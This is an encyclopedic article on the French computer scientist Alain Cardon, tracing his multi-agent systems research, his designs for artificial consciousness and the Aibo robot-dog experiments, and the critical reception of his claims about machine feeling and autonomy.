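# Alain Cardon: a French computer scientist's path from multi-agent systems to artificial consciousness

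## Posts at Le Havre and Paris, and early work on cooperating software agents

Alain Cardon is a French computer scientist. His field is multi-agent systems, programs in which many small units of software, called agents, work side by side and exchange messages. He argues that such a program could produce thoughts intentionally and feel them, which he calls artificial consciousness. He was a professor at the Université du Havre in Normandy and belonged to LIP6, the large computer science laboratory of Université Pierre et Marie Curie (Paris 6). After retiring, he worked with LITIS, a laboratory at the engineering school INSA Rouen. The library record of Cardon's *Information organization of the universe and living things* (2021) gives his year of birth as 1946. Where he studied and what he did before the mid-1990s are unknown.

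Philosophers and neuroscientists can argue about conscious machines without listing the parts of the program, but a programmer has to specify them. According to its publisher, Cardon's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets out an architecture of basic components that exchange information and organise themselves, drawing on psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and the mathematics of complex systems. Apart from the claim about consciousness, this is a multi-agent system. Part of what Cardon claims is therefore ordinary computer science, and researchers can test whether such programs organise themselves and whether anyone can steer them. Cardon had long experience with such systems, but it gives him no special authority on whether the organised whole would feel anything.

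### Le Havre, LIP6 and Rouen

The earliest firm date linking Cardon to a laboratory is February 1998, when LIP6 issued his research report *Les systèmes adaptatifs à architecture d'agents dynamiques* (1998), which was already an attempt at artificial consciousness. Paris 6 had formed LIP6 in January 1997 from its older computing laboratories. With more than 300 people, including doctoral students, it was among the biggest in France.

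His professorship, however, was in Normandy, at the Université du Havre's institute of technology (IUT du Havre), according to the staff list of 30 June 2000 in LIP6's *Rapport d'activités & Prospectives*. The same list also includes professors from Reims, Troyes and Amiens. Cardon's team, which worked on objects and agents for information systems and simulation, had grown by more than half since 1996, mainly by taking in academics from other universities. He also sat on the laboratory council, which had forty members and met about every three months.

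The Université du Havre's *Dossier d'habilitation* (2004), its application to run a master's degree in mathematics and computer science, lists Cardon as a *professeur des universités* (full professor) in the national section for computer science, attached to the Laboratoire d'Informatique du Havre. It lists the subjects he could teach as databases, functional programming, artificial intelligence and software engineering, and his research topics as artificial consciousness, the modelling of adaptive systems, and multi-agent systems. The date of his appointment is unknown, but he was at Le Havre by June 2000 and still there in 2004. He also belonged to LIP6 in Paris for at least part of that time, so the two attachments overlapped.

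Later notes simplify this. The publisher of *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* describes him as a professor "retired from" LIP6, which suggests he held a chair in Paris. He may have held one at the end of his career, but this is unknown. He retired sometime between 2004 and 2018. The same note describes him as leading research at LITIS, but the CNRS, France's national research organisation, lists him as an associate researcher there. Laboratories usually give that title to people who share in their work without holding a post. The CNRS entry seems more reliable.

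The move to Rouen was also a smaller change than it looks, because LITIS is shared by INSA Rouen, the Université de Rouen and the Université du Havre. Cardon and his co-author there, Mhamed Itmi, had given conference papers together as early as 1998. The publisher's note for their book on autonomous machines describes Itmi as a lecturer at INSA Rouen who specialises in decision support and simulation.

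### Agents, self-organisation and emergence

In this literature, an agent is a small program that acts on its own, exchanges messages with other agents and pursues a local task. The behaviour of a multi-agent system comes from the interactions among its many agents, and no master program holds the solution. Hutzler and Melliti's course slides, *Intelligence Artificielle Distribuée Systèmes Multi-Agents*, contrast classical artificial intelligence, which starts from an isolated thinker, with distributed artificial intelligence, which starts from a community of thinkers. Cardon's colleagues at LIP6 borrowed the ideas of negotiation and teamwork from sociology and also drew on biology. One group there had built an ant simulation with specialists in animal behaviour.

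Ants are the usual example. Suppose two paths lead from a nest to some food, and one takes a minute to walk while the other takes two. Ten ants set out, five on each path. For the first few minutes each ant keeps to its path, leaving one unit of scent per crossing. After four minutes, the five ants on the short path have each made two round trips, leaving 20 units of scent in total, while the five on the long path have each made one, leaving 10. If the next ant chooses in proportion to the scent, it has a two-in-three chance of taking the short path. Each ant that does so adds more scent, which makes the next ant slightly more likely to follow. Because old scent evaporates, the trail on the long path fades.

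The colony prefers the short path, although no ant has compared the two. This is self-organisation, in which parts form an ordered whole without a central plan. Biologists call coordination through traces left in the surroundings stigmergy. The colony's preference is emergent, meaning that nobody could infer it from the ants taken singly, since one ant watched alone would walk down either path.

Anyone can work out the result from the rule each ant follows and the way the ants affect one another, as in the sum above, and then check with a stopwatch which path is shorter. Emergence gives Cardon a respectable way to say that thought could arise from parts that don't think. The comparison with minds is difficult, though, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a program feels its thoughts.

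### Emergencies and workshops

A large share of Cardon's papers from the late 1990s are about emergencies. In an industrial accident, for example, many people send reports, each sees only part of the event, and they may disagree about what is happening. Cardon used agents to model information systems for such situations. A 1997 conference paper was about representing the intentions of the people who communicate, and a 1998 article treated crisis management as a process of interpreting several points of view at once. Also in 1998, he wrote a paper with Itmi and F. Lesage on decisions made under urgency. Cardon's interest in minds seems to enter his work here, because the designer of a program that represents its users' intentions needs some account of what an intention is, even though representing them does not give the program intentions of its own.

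The same line of work led to systems meant to warn of accidents before they happen. In 2000, Cardon wrote with Hadhoum Boukachour and Claude Duvallet, both lecturers at Le Havre by 2004, about preventing technological risks. Others in the department took the subject further. In the university's 2004 dossier, Thierry Galinho describes computing how close agents are when each carries a feature of meaning, and Michel Coletta studies how agents can form clusters while the program runs. In an invented example, one agent stands for "smoke", another for "tank 4" and a third for "west wind". If the three are close enough, they form a group that stands for a situation somebody should look at. Cardon also used groups of meaning-carrying agents in his designs for an artificial mind.

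Factory scheduling was the other big subject. In the job-shop problem, a planner wants a good timetable for several jobs in a workshop. Each job must pass through certain machines in a fixed order, and each machine can handle one job at a time. Ten jobs can queue at a single machine in 3,628,800 orders, and with ten machines the number of combinations is about 4 followed by 65 zeros. Many of those are impossible to carry out because the queues block each other, but far too many remain for a computer to try them all.

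Cardon, Galinho and J.-P. Vacher combined genetic algorithms with negotiation between agents here. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, and repeatedly discards the poor ones and combines and slightly alters the good ones. For the negotiation, in one of their papers they used a contract net, in which an agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the best bid wins. They also aimed at several objectives at once, which matters in a real workshop because the timetable that finishes soonest may not best meet the delivery dates.

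With Duvallet and Bruno Sadeg, Cardon also worked on "anytime" multi-agent systems for electronic commerce. An anytime program has an answer ready whenever the user interrupts it, and a better one if the user waits. The technique suits agents well enough because agents that negotiate continuously have no natural stopping point.

### Doctoral research at Le Havre

Cardon's page on theses.fr, the French register of doctoral theses, lists keywords such as ant algorithms, stigmergy, dynamic graphs, ecosystems, levels of description and fault tolerance. Three lines of research by people around him closely match these keywords. It is not known whether he supervised or examined the doctoral work in each case.

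Antoine Dutot's thesis, written at the University of Le Havre between 2001 and 2005, is the best documented. It is about how to spread a program made of many interacting parts over several computers. Each computer should carry a fair share of the load, but parts that exchange many messages should sit on the same computer, because messages between machines are slow. Putting every part on one machine would avoid those slow messages but leave the other computers idle.

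Suppose a program has six parts, A to F, to be divided between two equal computers. A, B and C exchange messages all the time, as do D, E and F, and the only other traffic is an occasional message from C to D. The best division puts A, B and C on one computer and D, E and F on the other, so that only the messages from C to D pass between them. But in the programs Dutot had in mind, the pattern keeps changing, so a division computed at the start becomes outdated. F may start to exchange messages with A, new parts may appear, or a computer may drop out.

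Dutot used colonies of digital ants to redo the division continuously. Each colony is assigned to one computer. Ants of the same colony cooperate to find groups of parts that communicate heavily, which Dutot calls organisations, and try to claim them for their computer. Ants of different colonies compete, which keeps any one computer from collecting everything. The method adjusts the size of the colonies to allow for computers of unequal power. Dutot implemented it in a program called AntCO², which rebalances the placement as parts come and go. Whatever his role in the thesis, Cardon contributed to this line of work, publishing a chapter on competing ants and the detection of organisations with Dutot, Frédéric Guinand and Damien Olivier in 2006.

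The keyword "fault tolerance" refers to a different problem, which is what happens when one of the computers fails. The standard remedy is replication, which means running copies of an agent on other machines so that one of them can take over. Copies use computing time, so copying every agent all the time is wasteful. Researchers at LIP6 therefore wanted to apply replication while the program runs, with the agents' own reasoning helping to decide where the system needs protection. They named crisis management as the application and cited Cardon's 1997 work on it. The choice is sensible because networks are likely to break in an emergency. *DARX*, by Marin, Bertier and Sens, presented a framework for building agent programs with this kind of adaptive protection. Olivier Marin belonged to both the Le Havre laboratory and LIP6. *Towards Adaptive Fault-Tolerance For Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*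 proposes a framework with the same purpose and reports promising results from tests of an implementation.

The terms "ecosystems" and "levels of description" fit the research of Cyrille Bertelle, Damien Olivier and Pierrick Tranouez, who simulated rivers and estuaries. In 2000 the three of them, with Véronique Jay and Cardon, presented a multi-agent system for computing fluid flow. Tranouez, Lerebourg and colleagues (2003), in *Changing the Level of Description in Ecosystem Models*, explain that flow is important to the biology because moving water carries matter through the ecosystem and is one of the main causes of the structures that form in it. Bertelle's method detected such structures during the computation and put each one back into the simulation as an object. An eddy that began as thousands of separate particles could then be treated as a single object, and several eddies might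 in turn form a larger one.

This is a practical use of emergence. The program has to detect that a whole has formed and then work with it, whereas in the ant example only the human observer sees the path. An artificial mind would have to do something similar to perceive its own thoughts.

In its plan for a research master's degree, the Université du Havre (2004) put Cardon and Joël Colloc in charge of the part on adaptive complex systems, with a syllabus that ran from open systems and "agent genetics" to systems in the cognitive sciences. Bertelle, Guinand and Olivier were to join them for a course on models of living things, including how organisation emerges in insect societies.

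Cardon kept working on practical problems after he took up consciousness. The online bibliography *Alain Cardon* lists at least 29 papers from 1997 to 2018, although one, on repairing aortic aneurysms, is probably by someone else with the same name. Much of the work listed from 2002 to 2004 is about very large multi-agent systems, and artificial emotions first appear as a topic in 2005. Papers about on-demand transport follow in 2014 and 2016. The last entry, from 2018, when he was over seventy, presents a multi-agent model for maintaining wind farms.

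## The first designs for an artificial consciousness, 1998 to 2006

In his 91-page LIP6 report of February 1998, Cardon starts from the brain and the central nervous system and treats consciousness as an organisation that generates thought by emergence. He then describes a symbolic model that reproduces some features of consciousness as an adaptive, self-organising system. He ends with a design for a program of changing agents whose structure keeps re-forming while it runs. He presents the design as something a programmer could build, but does not claim to have built it.

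Few computer scientists studied consciousness at the time. Gérard Sabah recalls in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (2022) that researchers in artificial intelligence had long considered it too vague to study. He came to the subject through programs that process human language. Suppose a text states that John writes every "o" as an "x", and then quotes him: "we arrive txmxrrxw". A program that looks up each word before it works out the meaning gets stuck on the last one. To recover, it has to detect that its own procedure has failed, and change it. Sabah concluded that such a program needs a kind of self-awareness. Today's language models read the sentence without trouble, which weakens the argument, but the obstacle was real in the 1990s.

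Cardon probably came to artificial consciousness through his work on emergencies. Nobody can list every possible accident in advance, so the agents have to form their groups while the program runs. Calling such a group a thought takes a small further assumption, and claiming that the program feels it takes a much larger one. Cardon also kept citing a colleague from the emergency work. When he wrote about conscious robots in 2006, he cited the Le Havre thesis on interpreting discussions among many participants by F. Lesage, his co-author on urgent decisions.

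### The books

Eyrolles published *Conscience artificielle et systèmes adaptatifs* in 1999 or 2000. Cardon gave the date as 1999 in his 2006 article, but *Towards an Emotional Decision-Making*, which he wrote with Camus, lists it as 2000. Books that appear around New Year often end up with two dates, which may explain the difference.

Vuibert published Cardon's *Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* in 2004. *Conscience*, an entry in Diccan, a French dictionary of digital art, instead lists the publisher as "Automates intelligents", which may be the name of a series. In 2005 Hermès-Lavoisier published *La complexité organisée*, on adaptive systems and what Cardon called the organisational field.

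French colleagues discussed the 2004 book most closely. A working group on machine consciousness summarised it in the Académie des technologies' *Vers une technologie de la conscience ?* (2013). Cardon based his argument on two assumptions, that a computer can calculate any thought and that thinking requires a physical body in contact with its surroundings. For the second, he drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who held that an organism can think only if it constantly has emotions about the state and posture of its body. The design therefore needs an elaborate robot and a computer that can run a great many processes at once.

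Cardon also responded to objections to the first assumption. Some people object on religious or spiritual grounds. Others suspect that thought depends on matter and time being continuous, whereas a computer works in separate steps. Others accept that thought consists of separate steps but think there are too many for any present computer. The working group found his replies and his construction generally convincing as an account of what would be enough for a thinking machine, but was less sure that each part was necessary. It also found the book difficult in places and lacking justification in others, but "fascinating" in its scope.

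### From sensor to action

In a 2006 article in the journal *Cognitive Processing*, Cardon applied the design to autonomous robots. He complained that robotics had reduced behaviour to movement. To make a robot act intentionally, he proposed an artificial brain in two parts, each made up of a very large number of agents.

The first part builds a representation, a short-lived structure of active agents that stands for whatever the robot is dealing with. Signals from the sensors activate agents that carry a simple meaning, such as an object, a colour or a verb. These agents then send messages to others through ties that store the robot's experience. If a ball has often appeared with a certain person, seeing a ball also activates the agent for that person. In the 2004 book Cardon calls the resulting groups "aspectual agents".

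The system also has to keep track of itself, and with a thousand agents active at once, a list of what each is doing would be useless. In *Massive multi-agent systems control*, Jean-Charles Campagne, Cardon and colleagues proposed to represent and control such an organisation through its morphology, or shape. Roughly, the program treats each agent as a point, places agents with related roles near each other and analyses the clusters. Campagne wrote a doctoral thesis on this at Paris 6 in 2005.

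The agents in the second part of the brain, which Cardon calls morphological, measure and represent the shape of the first part, and also act on it. The first part changes in response, which alters its shape, and the cycle repeats until the whole settles. Cardon calls this settled condition a "state of thought". The robot also gets its sense of its own body by representing the shape of its hardware.

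He distinguished two levels of consciousness in such a system. Core consciousness is the perception of oneself while perceiving the world. Extended consciousness places the individual in time, so that a robot facing a closed door could connect it with yesterday's closed door and with where the robot hopes to be in ten minutes.

In the fuller version of the model, emotion is a disturbance in how the agents group. Certain groups form and dissolve in a regular rhythm, which distorts the representation of an object. The kind of distortion corresponds to the kind of emotion, and a faster rhythm means a stronger emotion. Cardon developed this part of the design with Mickaël Camus, who worked at LIP6 and at the computing school Epitech. They presented their paper in 2005 at a workshop on agents at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They wanted to include emotion because it allows a machine in a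 hostile environment to decide quickly. Once the agents have settled, the system turns the resulting form into a plan and sends orders to the motors.

### An illustration: a chair in the way

In this invented example, a small robot is rolling across a room towards its charger at 40 centimetres a second, and there is a chair in its path.

At first the agents "charger", "low battery" and "forward" are active and exchange 12 messages a second. Then the distance sensor picks up the chair, which activates "close", "ahead" and "blocked", and these exchange 4 messages a second. The morphological agents register one large cluster with three quarters of the traffic and a small one with the rest. As the chair gets nearer, the small cluster grows until it also exchanges 12 messages a second. The two clusters are now equal in size but call for incompatible movements, since the wheels can't act on both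 "forward" and "blocked".

The second part of the brain favours coherent shapes. It weakens "forward" and strengthens "go round", an agent with ties to both "blocked" and "charger". The two clusters merge into one. If the shape then stays the same over several measurements, the system has settled, and in Cardon's terms the robot is thinking about going round the chair to reach the charger.

Suppose the system measures its shape ten times a second, and a calm robot waits for five unchanged measurements before it acts, rolling another 20 centimetres as it waits. If the low battery has produced something like anxiety, the robot might wait for only two and roll 8 centimetres. It turns sooner but risks acting on a half-formed representation. Turning changes what the sensors pick up, and the cycle starts again.

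A cheap robot vacuum cleaner can avoid the chair with a single rule: if anything is closer than 30 centimetres, turn. It applies that rule whatever it is doing. The extra machinery in Cardon's design makes the meaning of "close" depend on the rest of the representation. If the robot's aim were to push chairs under a table, the same sensor reading would lead it to roll on. That is a reasonable sense of "intentional", and it doesn't require the robot to feel anything. An ordinary planning program can also provide this flexibility, so the case for Cardon's version depends on how well it handles situations that nobody planned for.

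### What ran and what stayed on paper

Parts of Cardon's model did run, although the Académie's working group said it had remained "on paper". The group was right about the design as a whole.

As part of PALOMA, Camus's project for simulating and building autonomous systems, Camus and Cardon developed a decision-making level for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. By February 2006 they had a program with more than a thousand agents, each running seven processes at once. It was too demanding for the dog's hardware, so it ran on an Apple laptop. Aibo could recognise Alain, Mickaël, a ball, a bone and the colour pink about 90% of the time. When the ball and the bone were in view, the agents for "ball" and "bone" grouped together, and "sympathy" joined them. "Sympathy" came from stored ties rather than a sensor, because the robot had earlier connected a person it liked with a ball or a bone. As the group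 then narrowed to "bone", the robot's movements became more definite.

In July 2006 they added emotions. Without emotions, the robot set out to play ball with Alain and succeeded. With sorrow, joy and love active at the same time, it lost track of its aim and didn't play. The failure was realistic in that overwhelmed people do something similar, but it also showed that emotion, as the program handled it, could spoil a decision, even though they had included it to make decisions faster.

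That October they linked two Aibo robot dogs by wifi and tried to merge their agents while both were running. They distinguished three possible outcomes: one robot might take the lead, the two might form a new joint shape, or they might have nothing in common and stay separate. By Cardon's definition, the joint shape would presumably be a single thought spread across both robots.

The program implemented only part of the model. It had a large organisation of agents, groups that formed while it ran, a way to observe their shape, and plans that moved a robot. Its treatment of emotion was much simpler than the theory's. "Pleasure" was a named agent linked to the ball, the cushion, the colour pink and Alain. The team left the rhythmic groups that were supposed to constitute an emotion for later, along with, as far as the experiments show, anything like extended consciousness. The team kept its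 detailed results private and referred to patents, which made it hard for anyone else to check the work. Camus completed his thesis on the self-adapting system at Paris 6 in 2007.

### How French colleagues placed the work

The French researchers interested in artificial consciousness formed a small circle. Sabah names François Anceau, Cardon, Jacques Pitrat and himself as computer scientists who pursued it despite the metaphysical objections of many colleagues. Anceau had published a book on the objective study of consciousness in 1999. Sabah also handled Cardon's 2006 article for *Cognitive Processing* and co-chaired the Académie's working group with the roboticist Philippe Coiffet. The group chose three models to examine, which were Cardon's, Pitrat's and Sabah's own. It reasonably explained that few published models are precise enough to program, but these connections made it a sympathetic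 judge of Cardon's work.

The group presented its findings to the Académie in June 2012. The text belongs to a series on which the Académie does not vote, so it represents only the group's views. The group asked whether a machine could perform any of the functions that people attribute to their own consciousness, and if so, which ones. It avoided the question of whether a robot could be conscious. It also proposed combining the three models into one.

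In the combined machine, Cardon's part comes first. It takes the data from the sensors and produces emotions, which stay below the level of consciousness, and explicit thoughts, which go into short-term memory. The emotions, the thoughts and the machine's basic needs, such as energy, together give rise to goals. Sabah's model, CARAMEL, then directs attention and sends some items to its own processes for reflecting on what the machine is doing, and others to Pitrat's problem solver, CAIA. CAIA had been running for more than twenty years, and parts of CARAMEL had also run. Cardon's part was therefore the least tested of the three, and the other two would depend on it for their input.

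The group judged the result against Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall's five minimum requirements for a conscious agent. The agent must represent its surroundings, choose which parts to attend to, imagine things it does not perceive, use what it imagines to plan, and have emotional states that evaluate the plans. The group thought the combined model would meet the first and last requirements and partly meet the others, but admitted that this was more intuition than demonstration. It saw no technological barrier to building the machine, but expected it to take a great deal of work. Ten years later Sabah described the synthesis as entirely theoretical.

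Joël Colloc, Cardon's former colleague at Le Havre, took the prospect seriously enough to write about its ethics in *L'éthique des systèmes d'information autonomes vers une pensée artificielle* (2017). He used a scale of systems by the theorist Jean-Louis Le Moigne, in which a system at the ninth level can judge its own decisions and set its own aims. Colloc placed autonomous multi-agent systems at that level, which is higher than the Aibo program's abilities would justify.

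### Whether organisation is enough for feeling

All of this is about what the machine does with information. The philosopher Michel Bitbol criticizes the whole search for artificial consciousness. His *La conscience artificielle* (2025) has a chapter on the "naturalist" dodge in the neuroscience of consciousness and another on four strategies for (not) confronting the problem of phenomenal consciousness in robots. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as how pain feels or how red looks. A common way to dodge the problem is to explain something related, such as how a brain monitors itself, and then treat the feeling as explained too.

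The worry applies to the robot and the chair. An engineer could list every message, every cluster and every correction by the morphological agents, and the list would explain why the robot turned left. But the list would be just as accurate if the robot had no experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers calls explaining why such functions come with any experience the hard problem. It is not among the three obstacles that Cardon answered in 2004, which all concern whether a machine can compute thoughts. Someone could grant that a machine can do this and still doubt that it would feel them.

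Cardon's approach does allow an answer similar to Daniel Dennett's, which the Académie's group also reports. Dennett compares consciousness with life. Nobody now thinks that an organism could grow, feed, repair itself and reproduce but lack some further ingredient called life, so explaining all the functions explains life. If consciousness is similar, feeling a thought could simply be one part of the system representing the activity of the other, in a body, with emotions that alter the process. In *Au-delà de l'intelligence artificielle*, Cardon (2018) still promises to show how humans come to feel their thoughts as well as how they generate them.

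The two sides disagree about the comparison with life. Biologists had to explain behaviour that anyone could observe. An explanation of pain has to account for the hurting itself, and it isn't obvious that an account of behaviour and self-monitoring can do that. Cardon's second layer doesn't obviously help, because it too consists of agents exchanging messages. The Académie's group made a similar point against the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had likened consciousness to a computer's operating system. The group remarked that operating systems had supervised other processes for fifty years without the slightest sign of consciousness.

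Cardon could reply that an operating system has no body or emotions and does not reshape itself along with what it supervises. Those differences are real, but he would need to explain why they produce feeling, when they might only produce a more flexible robot. Colloc's account of human perception is another reason for doubt. He describes the brain as partly a gland, whose hormones give perceived objects an emotional colour, and says this is how we come to feel them. If the chemistry matters, a rhythm among software agents may be a poor substitute for it.

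Asking the machine whether it was conscious would not settle much either. The Académie's group quotes the view that only the machine could affirm this, but the Aibo program could already output "pleasure" because someone had given an agent that name.

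## Models of mental illness and autonomous machines at Rouen, 2012 to 2016

Cardon's 2006 model described a thought as a temporary grouping of active elements. During his years with LITIS, he and the psychiatrist Pierre Marchais explored the idea that a mental disorder might occur when this grouping goes wrong. Both men belonged to AEIS, an interdisciplinary academy of sciences, and their nine-page article appeared in the journal *Annales médico-psychologiques* in spring 2013. In 2016, Cardon and Mhamed Itmi published a book-length design for a machine with its own aims and a basic sense of self.

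### Mental illness as disturbed flow

Marchais and Cardon (2013), in *Des attracteurs et régulateurs en pathologie mentale*, describe a person's psychic system, the whole organisation that generates thoughts, as a set of networks with activity flowing through them. They call this activity energy, but they use the word in a sense that concerns information and shape, so it can't be measured in joules.

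Two kinds of controller act on the flow. A regulator is a network that manages the system's basic elements and the structures they form, which makes ordinary behaviour possible. An attractor controls the networks of relations among those elements. It can become independent of the rest of the system and change how the elements group and behave, and problems begin when attractors weaken the regulation.

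In mathematics, an attractor is the state, or set of states, that a system settles into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Marchais and Cardon use the word for a working part of the system that reshapes other parts, so theorems about mathematical attractors don't automatically apply to theirs.

In an invented example, a man is chatting in a park when a dog barks and frightens him. Every minute his regulators remove 30% of the fear, while an attractor that ties the bark to a childhood bite puts some back. If it puts back 20%, the fear shrinks by a tenth each minute, and about a third remains after ten minutes. If it puts back 40%, the fear grows by a tenth each minute and is more than two and a half times as strong after ten minutes. A modest change in the attractor has turned a fading fear into a growing one. Marchais and Cardon call such a switch a bifurcation and hold that bifurcations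 lead to mental disorders.

Marchais and Cardon then sort the disorders by how deep the disturbance goes. In neuroses, such as anxiety, phobias and obsessions, it is superficial. In psychoses, which include delusions and hallucinations, it reaches the general loop that regulates the whole psychic system. The man with the dog would be neurotic on this account, because one theme has escaped control while the rest of his thinking still works. They also treat the borders between disorders as fuzzy, which they think helps to explain why disorders occur together or turn into one another.

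The abstract contains little evidence. It compares clinical descriptions with concepts from computing and points out resemblances, but it mentions no patient data, simulation or treatment. Marchais and Cardon say they don't assume that the clinical and computing phenomena are identical. They conclude that the resemblance makes modelling possible, but the modelling remains to be done.

The resemblance is also too easy to find, because the theory can explain the man's fear growing or fading by saying afterward that an attractor was stronger than the regulators, or weaker. To test the theory, someone would have to measure the strength of each beforehand and predict which patients would get worse. Without such a measurement, the theory redescribes what psychiatrists already see, though a shared vocabulary might still help a psychiatrist and a programmer build something together.

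Marchais developed the subject further in *Troubles mentaux et interprétations informatiques*, a 224-page book that uses computing to try to understand how the psyche functions. Cardon also kept the two concepts and gave each a section in his 2018 book.

### From hardware to a body

*New Autonomous Systems* (Cardon and Itmi, 2016) begins with machines that are not autonomous in the book's sense, such as a cash machine. Its designers have to define and test every use in advance, including what it does when something breaks. Cardon and Itmi call this a conventional system, and want instead a complex system whose behaviour is emergent.

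They also reject a standard scheme for controlling robots, which they take from the engineer George Saridis. An organising level gives orders to a coordinating level, which passes them to an executing level. They object that the designer settles in advance how the machine will regulate itself, so the scheme cannot accommodate a new component that acts on its own initiative. The scheme also does not include a point of view, whereas they treat all knowledge as relative to one.

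Cardon and Itmi's alternative starts from the hardware, which they call the substratum. It can be any collection of electronic and mechanical parts whose state a program can read and whose actions it can command. The parts don't have to be in one machine. Their examples are the appliances and cameras of a connected house, and a system that regulates traffic across an urban area, partly by controlling the lights.

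In an invented version of the traffic system, a town has 200 junctions, each with lights, a camera and road sensors. The first layer of software contains one object for each physical part. An object is a passive description that other programs can consult. The object for a set of lights might record that they have been green towards the stadium for 12 seconds and are linked to a particular camera.

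Interface agents then represent this hardware to the rest of the system. They help form what Cardon and Itmi call artificial organs, each made of hardware and the program that coordinates it. The lights, camera and sensors at one junction could make up an organ. When the software represents all the organs as a single whole, with a condition and a posture, the system has corporeity, a sense of its hardware as its body.

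This is easy to imagine for a robot dog but harder for a town, which has no obvious posture and whose "body" ends where its sensors do. A unified picture of 200 junctions would still be useful, because a jam at one can start at another. But calling that picture a body adds little unless the system treats damage to the junctions as damage to itself.

### Agents that interpret, and a memory

Representations form in the interpretation system, which sits above the body. Its main components are conception agents, each holding an item of knowledge. In the invented town, for example, when a football match ends and cars pour out of a side street, the agents for "queue", "Saturday" and "stadium" become active, exchange messages and form a group that represents "crowd going home".

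These are ordinary agents, or agents in what the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called the weak sense. An agent in the strong sense would also have beliefs, desires and intentions. Cardon and Itmi give individual agents none of these, because they assume that only the whole architecture can have them, as patterns in the behaviour of many agents. This is a sensible choice, since finding desire in the system would be unsurprising if a programmer had written it into every agent.

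To keep thousands of agents from producing nonsense, a second population, the evaluation agents, steers the conception agents by incentives. What the conception agents do can in turn change how the evaluation agents steer them. The system also extracts a "semantic lattice", which specifies the dominant elements of meaning in each representation, according to the fourth chapter, *Generation of Current Representation and Tendencies*. After the match, for example, "queue" might dominate and "Saturday" might be background.

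This steering resembles the second layer of the 2006 model, but the idea predates that model. While Cardon was at LIP6, he and Lesage proposed, in *Toward Adaptive Information Systems*, organisations of agents that each represent their own form and then stimulate the others. Cardon and Itmi add a longer account of what the steering is for.

The fifth chapter, *The Notions of Point of View, Intent and Organizational Memory*, describes a memory that stores the system's "artificial life experiences". Its representations are meant to be somewhat subjective, formed from a point of view. The town's system might store the last match as an evening when it favoured the stadium traffic and delayed the buses, rather than only as a count of cars.

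Suppose the lights repeat a 90-second cycle, with 30 seconds of green for the side street, and one car crosses every two seconds while the light is green. Fifteen cars get out per cycle, but after a match 20 arrive, so the queue grows by five cars per cycle and reaches 60 after 18 minutes. With 50 seconds of green, 25 cars get out per cycle and the queue clears in another 18 minutes. A system with a stored record of the last match could lengthen the green light at the final whistle, before a queue formed.

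Cardon and Itmi provide procedures for the system to learn reactions to typical cases, learn a new case on its own, and get better at recognising cases after its designer intervenes.

### Tendencies and the minimal self

Tendencies are leanings that make the system attend to one thing and not another. Special tendency agents implant them. According to the sixth chapter, *Towards the Minimal Self of an Autonomous System*, tendencies give the system a choice of themes from which it draws its current intention, and this frees it from behaviour based only on cause and effect. They also give it a recognisable character among the systems and people it deals with.

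The town's system might have one tendency to keep traffic moving and another to protect people in danger. While it is emptying the stadium street, an ambulance approaches on the main road. The second tendency becomes dominant, "ambulance" replaces "queue" at the centre of the representation, and the system keeps the main road's light green, so sixty drivers wait a little longer.

This still seems to be cause and effect. The ambulance activates a tendency, the tendency changes the agents, and the agents change the lights, so the causal chain is longer than in a cash machine. The system does gain flexibility, much as the robot did with the chair. The tendency agents also make the desires less emergent than Cardon and Itmi's general principle suggests, because somebody has to supply the agents that implant the tendencies, even if the balance among them may emerge from the whole.

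Cardon and Itmi acknowledge this responsibility, writing that designing a system with tendencies is "definitely not a neutral conceptual action". If a council gave its traffic system a strong tendency to keep traffic flowing and only a weak one to protect pedestrians, that choice would change the town.

Cardon and Itmi use the term "proto-self" for what a system has when it intentionally generates representations under its tendencies. A system with a minimal self can also conceive that it produces its representations, perceive them as its own, store them and use them again. They think that such a system comes very close to using the pronoun "I" for what it does.

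With only a proto-self, the traffic system represents the ambulance and clears the road. With a minimal self, it also represents that it gave the ambulance priority itself, and it can return to that decision next time. This could help a good deal with learning from mistakes. The pronoun "I" is weak evidence of anything, since chatbots use it constantly. It matters more whether the system's record of its own activity is accurate and changes what it does next, and an engineer could check both. Cardon and Itmi then discuss the feeling of generating representations, which raises the same difficulty as the 2006 robot.

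### Two meanings of autonomy

Robotics engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can take the steps towards a goal by itself, even if somebody else chose the goal. Cardon and Itmi go much further and require the software to regulate all of the hardware without any external control ("sans aucun pilotage externe" in the French edition, *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes*). In their view, the system should behave as it wants, within the limits of a shared social life.

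Taken literally, this conflicts with other parts of the design, because designers decide which tendencies to include and one of the learning procedures relies on the designer's help. It probably means that people shape the system beforehand and occasionally correct it, but that it chooses its own aims in between. Calling such a system autonomous is still reasonable, since people are considered autonomous even though they don't choose to feel hunger or curiosity.

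A town might not want such a system to control its traffic, because the town wants shorter queues and a machine with its own desires could develop other goals. The extra autonomy makes more sense for a probe too far from Earth for an operator to respond in time.

A system that is autonomous in this sense can also depend on other systems. In *Global Autonomy of Distributed Autonomous Systems*, the book's last chapter, Cardon and Itmi describe how a system can grow by contacting an ordinary system over a network, reading the software layer that describes what that system can do, and adding some of those functions to its own. For example, the traffic system might take over the barriers of the stadium car park and let the cars out in batches. This is in some tension with the book's earlier warning that a merely reactive component weakens an autonomous system, although Cardon and Itmi require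 the new functions to be compatible with the old ones.

Two autonomous systems can also unite into a larger one that manages representations of the representations each has formed locally. Cardon and Camus had tried something like this with two robot dogs. If a neighbouring town had a similar traffic system, the two systems could come to treat both towns as one body.

Cardon and Itmi say that such systems communicate "inherently" and so tend to unite. This looks more like a feature of their design than a law about autonomous machines. By their own account, the need to communicate comes from certain tendencies, which designers put in. A designer who wanted two separate systems could presumably leave out the tendency to communicate, or block the network connection. The claim would be stronger if they had shown that a system without this tendency could not have a self.

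### Whether anyone has built it

In the English introduction, Cardon and Itmi call their models "perfectly implementable today" and leave scientists to decide whether to build them. The French wording, "bien implémentables", is milder and means something closer to "quite implementable".

The book goes beyond general ideas with 21 numbered algorithms, which begin with the general functioning of the system and go on to the activation of a tendency and the expression of a sense of self. The claim is plausible in the narrow sense that a determined programmer could probably write code for each algorithm.

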